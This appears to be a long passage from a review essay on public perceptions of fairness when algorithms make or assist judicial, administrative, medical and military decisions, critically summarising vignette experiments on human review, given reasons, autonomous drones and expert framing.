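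These results are compatible. Someone with less faith in human judges loses less when a robot replaces them and gains less when a judge supervises the robot. There are good reasons for such doubts. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite an experiment by Green and Chen on pretrial bail, in which people were more likely to depart from an algorithm's recommendation in ways that hurt African American defendants and helped white ones. A person who knows this won't find a judge's discretion reassuring. The Black liberals in the study may have had this in mind, but that is a guess, and it doesn't explain why conservatism should matter.

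Participants in Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's study who identified as African American gave higher fairness ratings than others, and expected more accuracy even from the machine alone (5.34 against 4.68). This is weak evidence of a wider difference, because they made up 26% of the sample, about twice their share of the population, and nearly four in five of all participants reported at least a four-year degree.

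### Does care count or not?

The two studies, which share two researchers, appear to disagree. Closer review raises fairness ratings in one but makes no difference to them in the other.

| | Hermstrüwer and Langenbach | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,598 | 7,651 |
| Cases | Police searches, school admission, refugee placement | Sentencing, bail, arbitration |
| Closer review | Official analyses every case in depth | Judge makes a thorough review |
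| Lighter review | Official analyses only some cases | Judge makes a brief review |
| Human without a machine | Always analyses in depth | Thorough or brief |
| Effect of closer review | 0.36 points more on a 7-point scale | Ratings insensitive |

In both studies, a lightly reviewed machine did about as well on average as a human without a machine. Their results differ on what more careful review adds.

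Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the two studies. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach found an advantage of high over low involvement in all three of their cases, and an overall difference that large would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand if there were no real effect. Chen and colleagues had a much larger sample, so they are unlikely to have missed an effect of the same size. Country is also an unlikely explanation, because Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants were American, and the groups that Chen and colleagues compare (White and Black, conservative and liberal) suggest that theirs were too.

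Hermstrüwer and Langenbach were presenting their project by the spring of 2021, before most people had used a chatbot, so another possible explanation is that people have since become more relaxed about machines. But in Swiss surveys by Baumann and colleagues, more people wanted humans to decide after ChatGPT's launch than before it. Attitudes in the United States may have moved differently, but there is no particular reason to think so.

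Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants each read three cases, and might have noticed the amount of human involvement only because it came up repeatedly. If so, the differences between procedures should have grown from the first case to the third. The researchers checked and found no such increase, apart from one marginal result.

The wording remains a possible explanation, and probably the main one. Under brief review, a judge still looks at every defendant's file. Under low involvement, participants read that the algorithm usually decides alone and the official only sometimes makes an analysis, so most applicants get no human assessment. Someone who thinks that everybody deserves to have a person look at their case would accept the brief review and object to the occasional one. On this reading, people care much more about whether a human looks at a case than about how long the review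 takes.

The evaluability hypothesis of Hsee and colleagues suggests another explanation for participants' apparent indifference between brief and thorough review. "Brief" is hard to judge in isolation. It might mean thirty seconds or an afternoon, and participants who never saw the thorough version had nothing to compare it with. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's low-involvement text is easier to judge because "usually" and "sometimes" indicate how often the human is missing. If this explanation is right, the apparent indifference comes from the study design, and people who saw both reviews side by side would prefer the thorough one, perhaps strongly.

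The setting might also matter, because people may trust a judge more than a police officer or a case manager to do a quick job properly. The studies differed in both setting and wording, so neither can be ruled out. An experiment that used Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's wording in a bail case would help to separate the two, and one that replaced "brief" with a number of minutes would show whether the word was too vague to register.

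### Human-washing

Based on their result, Chen and colleagues warn that if the public is content with minimal scrutiny, an institution can gain acceptance for a substantively flawed algorithm by using nominal human oversight to make it look legitimate. They call this "human-washing", after "greenwashing", in which a firm advertises a green image that its conduct doesn't justify.

Suppose a court uses an algorithm that overstates the risk posed by defendants from poor districts, and the public objects to a machine deciding on bail. The court announces that a judge now reviews every recommendation. The judge has half a minute for each case and approves nearly all the recommendations. The public's ratings recover to the level of an ordinary court's, but the algorithm still overstates the same risks and the same people stay in jail. This can happen even if the court sincerely believes that the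 judge is a safeguard.

The experiments show that the public is open to human-washing, but they do not show that courts practise it. Participants rated descriptions of procedures, so their answers do not show whether a judge with half a minute would notice the algorithm's errors. It would also be harsh to call the participants gullible, because a brief review may be enough when a procedure has no known flaw, and Hermstrüwer and Langenbach note that statistical models usually predict better than people do. The danger arises when the algorithm is flawed and outsiders have no way of knowing.

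In the research on procedural fairness that Hermstrüwer and Langenbach draw on, people who think a procedure is fair are more willing to comply with it and to cooperate with the authority behind it. A token reviewer could therefore make people more willing to comply with a court as well as rate it more highly, which makes this more serious than an ordinary public-relations trick. Defendants, who are best placed to object, might be persuaded that they had a proper hearing.

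Legal rules can also allow procedures with little human involvement. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, nobody should be subject to a decision based on fully automated processing, with some exceptions. Read literally, this rule separates decisions with no human involvement from those with some, roughly as the participants in these experiments did. Such a rule would permit Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's low-involvement procedure because the official keeps full discretion, even though the official tends not to use it.

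### Which part of the decision

*Humans versus machines* (Kern, Gerdon and colleagues, 2022) reports a large vignette experiment that varied who makes the final decision, along with the context and other features of the system. Participants rated decisions as equally fair whether a human was dominant or made the final decision after an automated recommendation, and they rated both as fairer than a decision by an algorithm alone. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach review some research that fits this finding. Simmons, for example, asked 600 people about bail decisions and found no difference in perceived fairness between a judge who had a computer program's help and one who did not.

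So far, then, the big step lies between having no human and having one. All these experiments treat the decision as a single event, however, and a judge does several things before she signs anything. Barysė and Sarel (2023), in *Algorithms in the court*, asked where in the process people would accept automation. They divided a court decision into four stages: gathering information (such as earlier cases), analysing it, choosing a decision, and carrying it out. For each stage, respondents picked the level of automation that they thought would best ensure a fair verdict, from none at all to full automation. The levels for the last two stages, slightly abridged, were these:

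| Level | Choosing the decision | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Human and computer both rank the options, and the human's ranking has priority | Computer acts once a human approves |
| Intermediate | Computer ranks the options and shows all results with its reasons | Computer acts unless a human vetoes it in a limited time |
| High | Computer shows a shortened ranking without reasons | Computer acts, and a human can override it afterwards |
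| Full | Computer ranks the options and shows nothing | Computer acts, and no human can intervene |

The low level for carrying out the decision is human sign-off, and the intermediate level is a veto.

For gathering information, 40% of respondents chose the intermediate level of automation, at which the computer collects and filters material and highlights what is relevant. For analysis, choice and implementation, only 17% to 21% chose that level, and the low level was the most popular. Barysė and Sarel found that the preferred level was about half a step lower for these three stages than for gathering information, on a five-step scale. They found no statistically reliable differences among the three.

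Respondents therefore cared more about the human staying in charge from the start of the analysis than about the signature at the end. A judge who lets the algorithm analyse the case and pick the outcome, then briefly reviews the result, would fall short of what most of them asked for, even though people in the courtroom experiments rated that judge as fair. The difference between joint and separate evaluation may explain this, since Barysė and Sarel's respondents could compare all the levels of automation, while participants who read one vignette could not.

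The survey is a weak basis for a firm conclusion. It had 269 respondents in Lithuania, recruited in 2021 through a legal news site, Facebook groups, personal contacts and a university for older people, and about a fifth of them worked in law. Barysė and Sarel asked about courts in general, not about a specific case. Their finding that lawyers want less automation than others in carrying out decisions is also weaker than reported. They give a p-value below 0.005 in the text, but the estimate of 0.29 with a standard error of 0.15 implies a value of about 0.05. If the difference is real, lawyers might be protecting their income, as Barysė and Sarel point out.

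The experiments on review intensity did not always specify which stages of a decision the human could skip. A "brief" review could mean that the judge skips the search for precedents, which hardly anyone would mind, or that she skips thinking about the sentence. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach were more specific. Under low involvement, the official usually gives up the analysis, which is one of the stages Barysė and Sarel's respondents wanted to keep human. That may be another reason why Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants noticed the missing human and those of Chen and colleagues did not.

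### Reasons instead of a reviewer

People may need only some sign that their particular case was considered, whether by a person or a machine. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, tested this by adding reasons to decisions without adding a human reviewer. Their preregistered experiment had 4,250 participants in Germany, matched to the population aged 18 to 69 by age, gender and education.

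The cases were administrative. An Afghan asylum seeker in Cologne asks to move to a reception centre in Hamburg, where he would be closer to his sister. A mother applies for a bilingual daycare place for her three-year-old. A business psychology graduate applies for a master's programme in psychology. Each participant read all three decisions, made either by a human or automatically, with one of five kinds of explanation:

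- None: only the outcome.
- Placebo: the outcome, with a statement that the decision followed the "applicable regulations".
- Abstract rule: the outcome and the general criteria, without applying them to the person.
- Counterfactual: the criteria, plus what would have had to be different for another outcome.
- Causal: the criteria, plus which facts of the case led to this outcome.

A rejected student might be told that she has too few credits in statistics, which is a causal reason, or that she would have got in with ten more, which is a counterfactual one. Only these two kinds of reason apply the rule to her. A placebo reason has the form of a reason but no content, which makes it similar to nominal oversight.

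Henning and Langenbach first found the usual fairness gap across the three contexts. Giving reasons made both human and automated decisions seem fairer, and individualised reasons did better than abstract reasons or none. They also helped automated decisions more than human ones, so the gap narrowed, and in some cases effectively closed, without any human looking at the case.

Giving a reason raised people's ratings of automated decisions, which is a problem for the view that people object to machine decisions because a human is missing. The reason did not put a mind behind the decision or add a person to blame. The result fits better with what Longoni and colleagues called uniqueness neglect, the fear that a machine will treat someone as an average case. A reason that names the student's own credits directly addresses that fear. Reasons also raised the ratings of human decisions, so people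 evidently don't assume that a human official has considered them individually.

There are limits to how far this applies. A daycare place matters a great deal to a mother, but her life doesn't depend on it. Bigman and Gray's participants objected far more strongly to a machine deciding on a child's surgery, and a well-written letter about the child's spine might not change their minds. In policing or sentencing, where people may distrust the authority itself, an individual reason might persuade them less, or it might matter even more.

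Institutions could also misuse reasons much as they could misuse a reviewer. Henning and Langenbach wrote stylised explanations for their vignettes rather than taking them from a working system. They point out that some machine-learning models are so opaque that it is practically impossible to say which inputs caused which output. An office using such a model could still send out fluent, individual reasons unrelated to how the model reached its decision, and the ratings might well improve.

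However, a false reason is easier to catch than an empty review. A student who is told that she lacks ten credits in statistics can check her transcript and appeal if the number is wrong, but she has nothing to check if she is told only that a member of staff reviewed her application.

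## Human authorisation of military force

Someone killed by a missile can't ask for reasons or appeal, so in war a human check has to come before the machine's choice takes effect. People who want such a check usually ask for a "human in the loop", which can mean at least three things. Suppose a drone is circling a village where insurgents may be training.

- Picking: a pilot watches the camera feed, decides whom to hit and fires.
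- Approving: software proposes a target, and nothing happens until an officer agrees.
- Interrupting: software picks a target and fires unless an officer stops it in time.

Approving an attack is human sign-off, and interrupting one is the veto from Jason's hospital, though the person may have only seconds to use it. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself after launch. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023), in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, give the Israeli Harpy as a possible example. It searches for enemy radar signals and dives on their source. Once it has found a suitable target, the people who launched it can no longer override it.

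Most of the experiments on public opinion compare autonomous weapons with picking, or with nothing at all, and skip the two arrangements in between.

### Opposition without a comparison

In 2018, the polling company Ipsos asked 18,795 people in 26 countries about weapons that would select and attack targets without human intervention. The question explained that with current drones, humans select and attack the targets. *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* reports that 61% opposed these weapons and 22% supported them. In the United States, 52% opposed them and 24% supported them. India was an exception, with 50% in favour.

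Campaigners for a ban cite such figures partly because the Martens Clause, a provision of the laws of war, appeals to the "dictates of the public conscience" where no specific rule exists. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, surveyed Americans in 2013 to see whether the public was as hostile to autonomous weapons as the campaigners claimed. About 55% were opposed. Asked to explain their views in their own words, opponents tended to cite moral principles, while most supporters wanted to protect American forces.

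Carpenter (2013), in *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons*, reports that military personnel, veterans and people with family in the military opposed these weapons more strongly than the general public did, even though the weapons could keep soldiers out of danger. Active-duty troops opposed them most strongly of all. The survey is old and covers broad groups, so it is weak evidence about the officers who would authorise strikes today. Carpenter also asked only about fully autonomous weapons, so her results can't show whether soldiers would accept a machine that proposes targets for an officer to approve.

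Michael Horowitz, a political scientist then at the University of Pennsylvania, suspected that the opposition depended on context. In *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), he describes putting a version of Carpenter's question to a convenience sample, meaning people who were easy to recruit and not a cross-section of the population. Some answered without any context. Others first read, for example, that autonomous weapons would protect American troops, or that they were or were not more effective than other weapons. Without context, 48% opposed the weapons, 38% supported them and 15% were unsure. Support rose significantly when Horowitz presented the weapons as more necessary, and he concluded that public opposition is "contextual".

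In *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016), a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, Carpenter objected that Horowitz had tested only conditions that were neutral or favoured the weapons. He had not asked people to imagine a malfunction, a massacre of civilians or a world in which war becomes easier to start. She also argued that such experiments measure when people will set their conscience aside rather than what they believe is right. People may support torture when a survey assures them that it will stop a bomb, without thinking it any less wrong.

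Horowitz replied that Carpenter had already shown opposition at the baseline, so the interesting question was how easily it would weaken. That is a reasonable defence of the design, but it means the experiment was unlikely to find that opposition had grown. Carpenter adds that 50% of participants remained strongly opposed even after reading that the weapons were necessary and effective. This is hard to reconcile with Horowitz's account, because it is no lower than the 48% opposed at the baseline.

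Horowitz's more useful point about both surveys was that a question about autonomous weapons alone does not distinguish people who dislike the autonomy from people who dislike all weapons. To do that, a researcher has to ask about two weapons with the same lethal effects that differ only in whether a person or a machine picks the target.

### A pilot or a program

Rosendorf and colleagues did this with 999 American adults, whom they recruited through the online platform Prolific in June 2022. Participants read that their country had joined a UN-mandated force fighting the insurgent group Boko Haram in Nigeria. The force suspects that there is a training camp in a nearby village, and its commander can send one of two drones. A human pilot controls one of them remotely and decides which target to hit. In the other, a computer program makes that choice "without further human input". Either drone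 might mistake civilians for insurgents. Participants said which one the commander should use, after reading one of five versions of the text:

- Control: no information about the risk of such mistakes.
- Equal risk: data from previous operations show the same risk for both drones.
- Equal risk with responsibility: the same, plus a statement that officers in the chain of command must minimise the risk and will answer for unlawful killings.
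- Unequal risk: the piloted drone is modestly more likely to make the mistake.
- Highly unequal risk: the piloted drone is much more likely to make it.

In the control group, only 7% chose the autonomous drone, the same share that chose HealthComp over an equally successful Dr. Jones. Rosendorf and colleagues report the other results as odds ratios. A share of 7% means odds of 7 to 93, or about 0.075. Telling people that the risks were equal multiplied the odds by 2.0, which turns 7% into about 13%. A modest advantage in accuracy for the autonomous drone multiplied them by another 10.2, which gives about 61%. Enlarging that advantage multiplied them by only 1.2 more, which gives about 66%, and chance could easily explain this last step. (I.e. the percentages after the 7% are reconstructions, and they would be somewhat off if the published ratios adjust for things like age and politics.)

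The jump from roughly 13% to 61% is very large for a small change in the text. Rosendorf and colleagues take it as evidence that attitudes to autonomous weapons are elastic. They are probably right, but a choice between two options exaggerates the shift. Someone who finds the two drones almost equally acceptable but slightly prefers the piloted one counts as rejecting the autonomous drone in one group and as preferring it in the next. The share of people who would tolerate an autonomous drone could therefore be much larger than 7%.

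Participants also saw both drones side by side, which should make the difference in risk easier to take into account. Bigman and Gray's readers saw only one decision-maker, which may be why a successful strike did not reliably narrow the gap.

Most people in the control group who chose the pilot worried about mistakes, for example that the program would be unable to tell enemies from civilians. To check how common this belief was, Rosendorf and colleagues asked 300 other Americans to estimate the risk of misidentification. The average guess was about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one. But even people who thought the risks roughly equal were more likely to choose the pilot, and most participants who read that the risks were equal also preferred the pilot. Expected errors therefore explain much, but not all, of the preference for a pilot.

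Some people objected, as Bigman and Gray would expect, that a computer feels nothing for the person it kills. Others held that killing should be left to humans as a matter of principle. Rosendorf and colleagues looked for a more specific version of this principle, that death by algorithm violates human dignity. A month after the main experiment, they asked 836 of the participants about dignity, including whether only humans should be allowed to kill other humans. Participants who cared more about dignity were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone, but this concern mostly gave way when the piloted drone was even modestly less accurate. In a separate survey of 1,037 people, 71% saw no difference in dignity between being killed by a piloted drone and by an autonomous one, although 41% thought it less ethical for a program to do the killing.

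Stating that officers would be held accountable for unlawful killings did not increase support for the autonomous drone, and participants rarely mentioned responsibility when they explained their choice. In the survey of 1,037, 57% said that it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for deaths caused by the autonomous drone, and 55% said the same of moral responsibility, but these beliefs did not predict which drone participants chose. These results fit poorly with the idea that people mainly want someone to blame, although that idea fitted the results on brief judicial review rather well.

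I would not dismiss accountability on this evidence, though, because of the study's design. The officers in the text were responsible for the operation whichever drone flew, so the statement gave the autonomous drone no particular advantage. And the analysis of what predicted people's choices included eight perceived differences between the drones but only about 160 people. If 7% of them chose the autonomous drone, as in the main experiment, that is about eleven people.

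A more basic limit is that a human commander decides to attack the camp and chooses the weapon in every version of the experiment. The versions differ in who picks the target within that attack, so participants never judged a machine that starts an attack by itself. No version had a machine propose a target for the pilot to approve.

Rosendorf and Smetana have since run a preregistered experiment with Vranka and Anja Dahlmann in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, published as *Mind over Metal*. According to the Peace Research Center Prague's summary, *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, support was higher in China than elsewhere, but people in all four countries responded similarly to information about the risk of hitting the wrong target. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Earlier experiments often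 used terrorists, which might have made people more permissive, so this finding removes one reason to doubt those experiments.

### When the pilot cancels the strike

Superiors have usually approved an attack before a soldier carries it out, and this changes what people expect of the person at the controls. Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz tested this in *AI in the Sky* with a case modelled on the film *Eye in the Sky*. Military and legal commanders have approved a missile strike on terrorists who are preparing a suicide bombing, but the missile could kill a child. The agent at the controls either launches the strike or cancels it.

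In the first of three experiments, 720 people from Mechanical Turk read that this agent was a human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI. They said whether its decision was morally wrong and rated how much blame it deserved from 0 to 100. Most people accepted either decision. More people thought it was wrong for the pilot to cancel (26%) than to launch (15%), while more thought it was wrong for the machines to launch (28%) than to cancel (20%). The pilot received more blame than the machines for cancelling (d = 0.28) and somewhat less for launching (d = 0.16).

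Malle and colleagues considered two explanations. People might think that a human has a stronger duty to launch than a machine, or they might think the duty is the same but excuse the two agents differently. So in the later experiments the researchers asked participants what the agent should do before revealing what it did. The answers hardly differed, with 83% saying that the human should launch, 83% the AI and 80% the drone. Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives*, likewise conclude that people impose the same norms on humans and machines in life-and-death decisions.

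The remaining explanation is that the commanders' approval excuses a pilot who launches the strike, because the pilot is following orders. A pilot who cancels it is defying them. People seem to see a machine as outside the chain of command, so the approval neither protects it from blame when it launches nor counts against it when it cancels.

Malle and colleagues tested this in their third experiment by having the pilot check with the commanders, who gave him full authority to decide. An ordinary pilot received over 20 points more blame for cancelling than for launching. For the pilot with full authority, the difference was 8.5 points. This reduction falls just short of the usual standard of evidence (p = .07), so the explanation is plausible but not established. They also stopped calling the drone "autonomous" after its first mention, and the difference between human and drone became too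 small to detect.

Many participants were excluded, which weakens the comparison. In the first experiment, 29% of those who read about the AI and 51% of those who read about the drone denied that it could be a moral agent, by writing, for example, that it was only a machine. Malle and colleagues left these people out. They argue that this doesn't bias the comparison of launching with cancelling, because most of the excluded people gave the machine little or no blame. But because these exclusions applied only to readers of the machine versions, random assignment no longer guarantees that the remaining readers are similar to those who read the pilot version. The excluded people may also have the strongest objection to machine decisions.

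In this case, humans choose the target and approve the strike, and then a pilot or a machine carries out the order or refuses. Human sign-off works in the reverse order, so the experiment can't show whether an officer's approval makes a machine's choice of target acceptable. It does show that people don't judge a human in the loop as if he made moral decisions independently of his superiors. Approval from above gave the pilot an excuse for risking the child's life and made it harder for him to justify sparing the child.

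This might not hold in every case. More than four in five participants wanted the strike to go ahead, so the pilot who cancelled it went against the wishes of most of them as well as his commanders. If the missile were likely to kill a whole school class, people might well blame the pilot who obeyed.

### How far support falls as the human withdraws

A larger and more recent survey covers more of the ground between human and machine. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, had Ipsos question 9,000 people in January 2026, 1,000 in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Everyone rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). Three of the uses did not involve killing, such as recommending evacuation routes. The other three did:

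- AI identifies potential targets for future air strikes.
- AI suggests options for attack during ongoing combat, using real-time data.
- An AI-controlled defence system detects and destroys enemy units "without human intervention".

Support fell in that order, and the autonomous system had the least support of all six uses in every country. Removing the human also reduced support more when the system could kill, with a larger drop between the suggestions and the autonomous system than between the comparable non-lethal uses.

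Even so, most publics did not reject the autonomous system. Its average rating fell below the midpoint of 4 on the 1-to-7 scale only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. (The paper mistakenly gives the midpoint as 3.5 in one place.) These results look much more favourable than those of the 2018 Ipsos poll, in which 60% of Chinese and 58% of Italian respondents opposed autonomous weapons. The war in Ukraine may have changed some minds in between. The wording probably matters too, since the 2026 item describes a defence system that destroys "enemy units", while the 2018 question asked about lethal autonomous weapons in war. Jungherr and colleagues call the defensive framing conservative, because the debate about autonomous weapons centres on offensive ones.

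They also found that people who objected in principle to machines making life-and-death decisions were less favourable to the autonomous system (a coefficient of −0.17, compared with 0.74 for belief in AI's general benefits). For all six uses taken together, the objection made practically no difference (−0.02). So a person can believe that a machine must never decide to kill and still have little objection to machines helping the military in other ways. People made a similar distinction in Jason's hospital, between HealthComp advising and HealthComp deciding.

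The survey was not a randomised experiment. Everyone rated all six uses, so respondents could see that the last kind of weapon operated without humans and the others apparently did not. Side-by-side ratings tend to sharpen such contrasts. The three lethal uses also differ in more than the human's role, since one concerns planning for future strikes, another fast-moving combat, and the third defence.

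### Approving and interrupting

Jungherr and colleagues classify the attack suggestions as "human-in-the-loop" use, but there is no human in the item's wording. Respondents have to infer from the word "suggestions" that a person decides, and they can imagine an officer who weighs every option or one who accepts the first suggestion. The item on identifying targets has the same problem. These two items come closest to testing human approval, but neither isolates it.

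None of the other experiments asked people to judge an officer who approves a machine's target or one who can only stop the machine. Horowitz varied the reasons for having autonomous weapons and left out the human's role. Rosendorf and colleagues compared a human picking the target with an autonomous weapon. Malle and colleagues let a pilot interrupt an order, but the order came from other humans. Bigman and Gray's drone cases did not divide the work between the colonel and the machine.

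Human approval of AI-selected targets already arises in practice. Jungherr and colleagues cite reports that AI-enabled target selection allowed the United States to hit an unprecedented number of targets in a short time in its 2026 strikes on Iran. People who accept AI target selection because they imagine a careful officer approving each target might think differently if they knew how little time each one got.

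This would be easy to test. Rosendorf and colleagues' scenario could include a drone that proposes a target and waits for the pilot's approval, and another that announces its target and fires after ten seconds unless the pilot objects. Some versions could also state how many targets the pilot handles in an hour. That number should matter to people if they mainly fear errors, as the answers about the two drones suggest, but not if they only want a human to have approved the strike.

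Malle and colleagues' results suggest a further problem with an interruption button. People blame a pilot more for cancelling an approved strike than for letting it go ahead, at least when most onlookers want the target dead. If people came to treat a machine's recommendation as they treated the commanders' approval, an officer would have to justify stopping the machine but not letting it proceed.

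## Describing the machine as an expert

The remedies in the last three sections mostly work by adding a human. Describing the machine as an expert leaves it in charge and is meant to raise confidence in it, for instance by giving its success rate. That might persuade people who expect HealthComp to do worse than Dr. Jones, but it doesn't address the objection that HealthComp feels nothing, or that nobody answers for its mistakes.

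### Two records, side by side and apart

In their ninth study, Bigman and Gray gave 201 people the case of Jason and asked whether Dr. Jones or HealthComp should decide about the operation. Some read that both had a success rate of 75%. The others read that the doctor's was 75% and the machine's 95%. The share who chose the machine was 7% when the success rates were equal and 72% when the machine's was higher.

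That is a very large shift, but 28% still wanted the doctor. His decisions went badly five times as often as the machine's, so over a hundred such children these people would accept about twenty more bad outcomes to keep a human in charge. Some of them may not have believed the figures, or may have thought that Jason's case was unlike the ones behind the 95%. Bigman and Gray tested only one size of advantage, so we don't know whether 80% against 75% would have been enough. In Rosendorf and colleagues' drone experiment, a modest advantage in accuracy produced nearly all of the effect, and a larger one added little.

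They then repeated the study with people who each read about a single decider. They excluded 73 of the 482 participants for failing comprehension questions, leaving 409. Every participant read that doctors succeed in 75% of such decisions on average, and that either HealthComp or Dr. Jones had been making these decisions at the hospital for three years, with a success rate of either 75% or 95%. Participants then gave a permissibility rating.

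This time the better record made no statistically significant difference. Averaged over both records, the machine scored 2.49 and the doctor 2.94. The expert machine scored 2.63, below the average doctor's 2.94, though this difference was just short of statistical significance (p = .067).

The manuscript overstates how much the decider mattered. It gives a partial eta squared of 0.34, meaning that the decider accounts for 34% of the variation in ratings once the effects of the other factors are set aside. But this figure follows directly from the F statistic that the manuscript prints beside it, F(1, 405) = 14.36:

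partial eta squared = (14.36 × 1) / (14.36 × 1 + 405) ≈ 0.034

The true share is therefore about 3%, and the manuscript probably has a misplaced decimal point. The gap is about 0.38 in Cohen's d, smaller than any in the first section's table of permissibility ratings.

The finding that expertise made no difference is also uncertain. If the groups were about equal in size, the machine with the average record scored roughly 2.35, and the one with the better record scored about a quarter of a point higher. With about 100 readers in each group, the study would miss a real effect of that size more often than not. Expert framing may help a machine slightly when people judge it on its own, but much less than it did in the choice.

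Dr. Jones also gained almost nothing from the better record. His average was 2.94 with the ordinary record and 2.94 over both records together. Perhaps people think any qualified surgeon may make such decisions, whether average or brilliant, so their ratings of who should be allowed to decide hardly depend on skill. If so, the machine's failure to gain much from its better record isn't due to a special prejudice against machines.

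### Why the comparison changes the answer

Bigman and Gray attribute the reversal to the difference between joint and separate evaluation. That is probably part of the explanation, but Hsee and colleagues' evaluability hypothesis doesn't fit perfectly, because the people who rated the expert HealthComp had just read that doctors average 75% and could compare its record with that.

The two versions of the study also asked different questions. As with the two drones, a choice can turn many slight preferences into a lopsided result, so a gap of under half a point on the permissibility scale could become a vote of 93 to 7. A better record may then be enough to make the same people switch their choice without making them much happier about machines. Asking people to rate both deciders side by side on the five-point scale could separate the two explanations. If the expert machine rated higher than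 the average doctor, the difference would come from seeing them together, and if it didn't, the choice format would be the likelier cause.

Patients and defendants usually face only one decider, while the hospital boards and ministries that buy the systems can compare several. Expert framing is therefore likely to persuade buyers more than the people subject to the decisions. A hospital could print the comparison in a leaflet, but Bigman and Gray's text included a similar sentence about the average doctor, and it didn't help much. Letting patients choose between the two deciders, with both success rates in front of them, might work better, though few hospitals would offer that choice.

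Defendants face a further difficulty because a judge's success rate is hard to determine. A court may learn that someone it released has committed another crime, but it never learns what the people it kept in jail would have done.

### A machine that sounds as if it cares

If the machine's main shortcoming isn't a lack of skill, one could try giving it feelings. In their eighth study, Bigman and Gray had 240 people read Jason's case and listen to a recording of HealthComp. In one version, the system spoke in an expressionless computer voice and said it had no emotions. In the other, it spoke expressively and claimed it could feel.

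Participants who heard the expressive voice thought HealthComp felt more, rating its capacity for experience at 1.95 out of 5, against 1.14 among those who heard the flat voice. But the two groups' permissibility ratings were nearly the same, at 2.43 and 2.29 (p = .321).

Bigman and Gray's analysis suggests that two opposing effects largely cancelled out. If they coded the two versions as in their other studies, the expressive voice raised permissibility by about 0.32 points by making HealthComp seem better able to think, and by about 0.24 points by making it seem better able to feel. It lowered permissibility by about 0.42 points in some other way, leaving the observed difference of 0.14. They suspect the "uncanny valley", the unease people feel about something almost but not quite human. That is a reasonable guess, but they didn't measure unease, and the calculation again depends on several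 ratings that the same people gave at one sitting.

The recording also changed beliefs only modestly. A score of 1.95 is well below the roughly 4 that people gave Dr. Jones for experience, so we can't tell from the study what would happen if people really believed that a machine could feel. Bigman and Gray call the study relatively inconclusive.

The voice slightly changed what people believed about the machine, but not whether they would let it decide. The success rate did change whom people chose, but only when they had to choose. Bigman and Gray don't report mind ratings for the expertise study, so we can't tell from it whether a machine with a 95% record also seems better at thinking.

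### What people have already heard

People who see a machine described as an expert usually already have some idea of what computers can do. Kramer, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2018), in *When Do People Want AI to Make Decisions?*, ran three surveys of about 100 people each to find out what correlates with a preference for computers. Participants read 18 scenarios and rated on a seven-point scale whether humans or computers should make the decision in each. In one scenario, a country is writing its constitution after a revolution and has to decide how to determine prison sentences.

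People who thought computers were good at complicated tasks were more willing to let them decide. So were people who had heard of or had experience with computers making that kind of decision. This link appeared in 16 of the 18 scenarios in one survey, but only 7 in the next. Questionnaires about personality, politics and moral values didn't predict preferences consistently, and neither did age.

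These surveys also tested human oversight by telling some participants that humans could override the computer's decisions and others that they couldn't. This made no detectable difference in any of the three surveys, even after the researchers added reminders. That is surprising because even light human involvement raised fairness ratings in the legal experiments. One reason may be that the computer still makes the decision when a human can override it, and the scale asked people to place themselves between computers and humans. Another may be that surveys of this size can easily miss a modest effect.

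Kramer and colleagues then tried to change people's minds about kidney exchanges. In these, patients who have a willing but incompatible donor swap donors with each other, and someone has to decide which patients to include in each round. Participants gave their preference, read an article about the process, and gave their preference again. Some articles ended with the claim that computers are believed to achieve higher success rates than humans, and others with the statement that computers already make this decision in some exchanges. Some had both and some neither.

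Across 177 people, preferences moved towards computers by 0.49 points on a five-point scale. But the article with neither sentence produced a statistically significant shift, while the shift from the article with only the success claim narrowly missed significance (p = .062). So the average shift can't be attributed to the success claim. The study had no group that answered twice without reading an article, so some of the shift may have come from learning what a kidney exchange is or from answering the same question twice.

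A last experiment, with 154 people, gave clearer results. Everyone read the plain article and then imagined hearing the claims from an authority they trusted. Both claims together moved people most, followed by the success claim alone, and the statement about current use moved them much less. That statement alone moved people 0.78 points towards computers, but when the text added that there wasn't enough data to say whether computers did better than humans, people moved 0.29 points towards humans.

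Kramer and colleagues suggest that people take current use as a sign of success, because they assume nobody would deploy a machine that worked badly. If so, a hospital that announces only that HealthComp has made these decisions for years is already presenting it as an expert. Bigman and Gray's "average" HealthComp also had three years of experience, so even their comparison group received some expert framing. That might partly explain why the gap between doctor and machine was fairly small in that study.

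### Experts in right and wrong

A 95% success rate measures how often decisions turn out well. But deciding whether to risk a child's life to spare him paralysis also requires judging which matters more, and it is hard to compile a record of success on such judgments. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (2025) describes MedEthEx, an early program that learned from a medical ethicist's verdicts on cases such as a patient refusing treatment. The program needs one definite answer for each case, so it can't learn from two ethicists who disagree, and medical ethicists disagree about both principles and cases. A claim that MedEthEx was right 95% of the time could only mean that it agreed that often with the ethicist who trained it.

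Myers and Everett tested whether people trust machines as moral experts. They described some advisors as human experts with extensive training and others as artificial moral advisors that draw on the latest advances in machine learning, so both were presented as having expertise. Only the first two of their four experiments, with 2,038 participants, compared human and AI advisors. Participants read dilemmas such as whether to smother a crying baby so that enemy soldiers won't find the people hiding in a cellar. The advisor recommended one of the two options and gave a short reason, worded the same for human and AI advisors.

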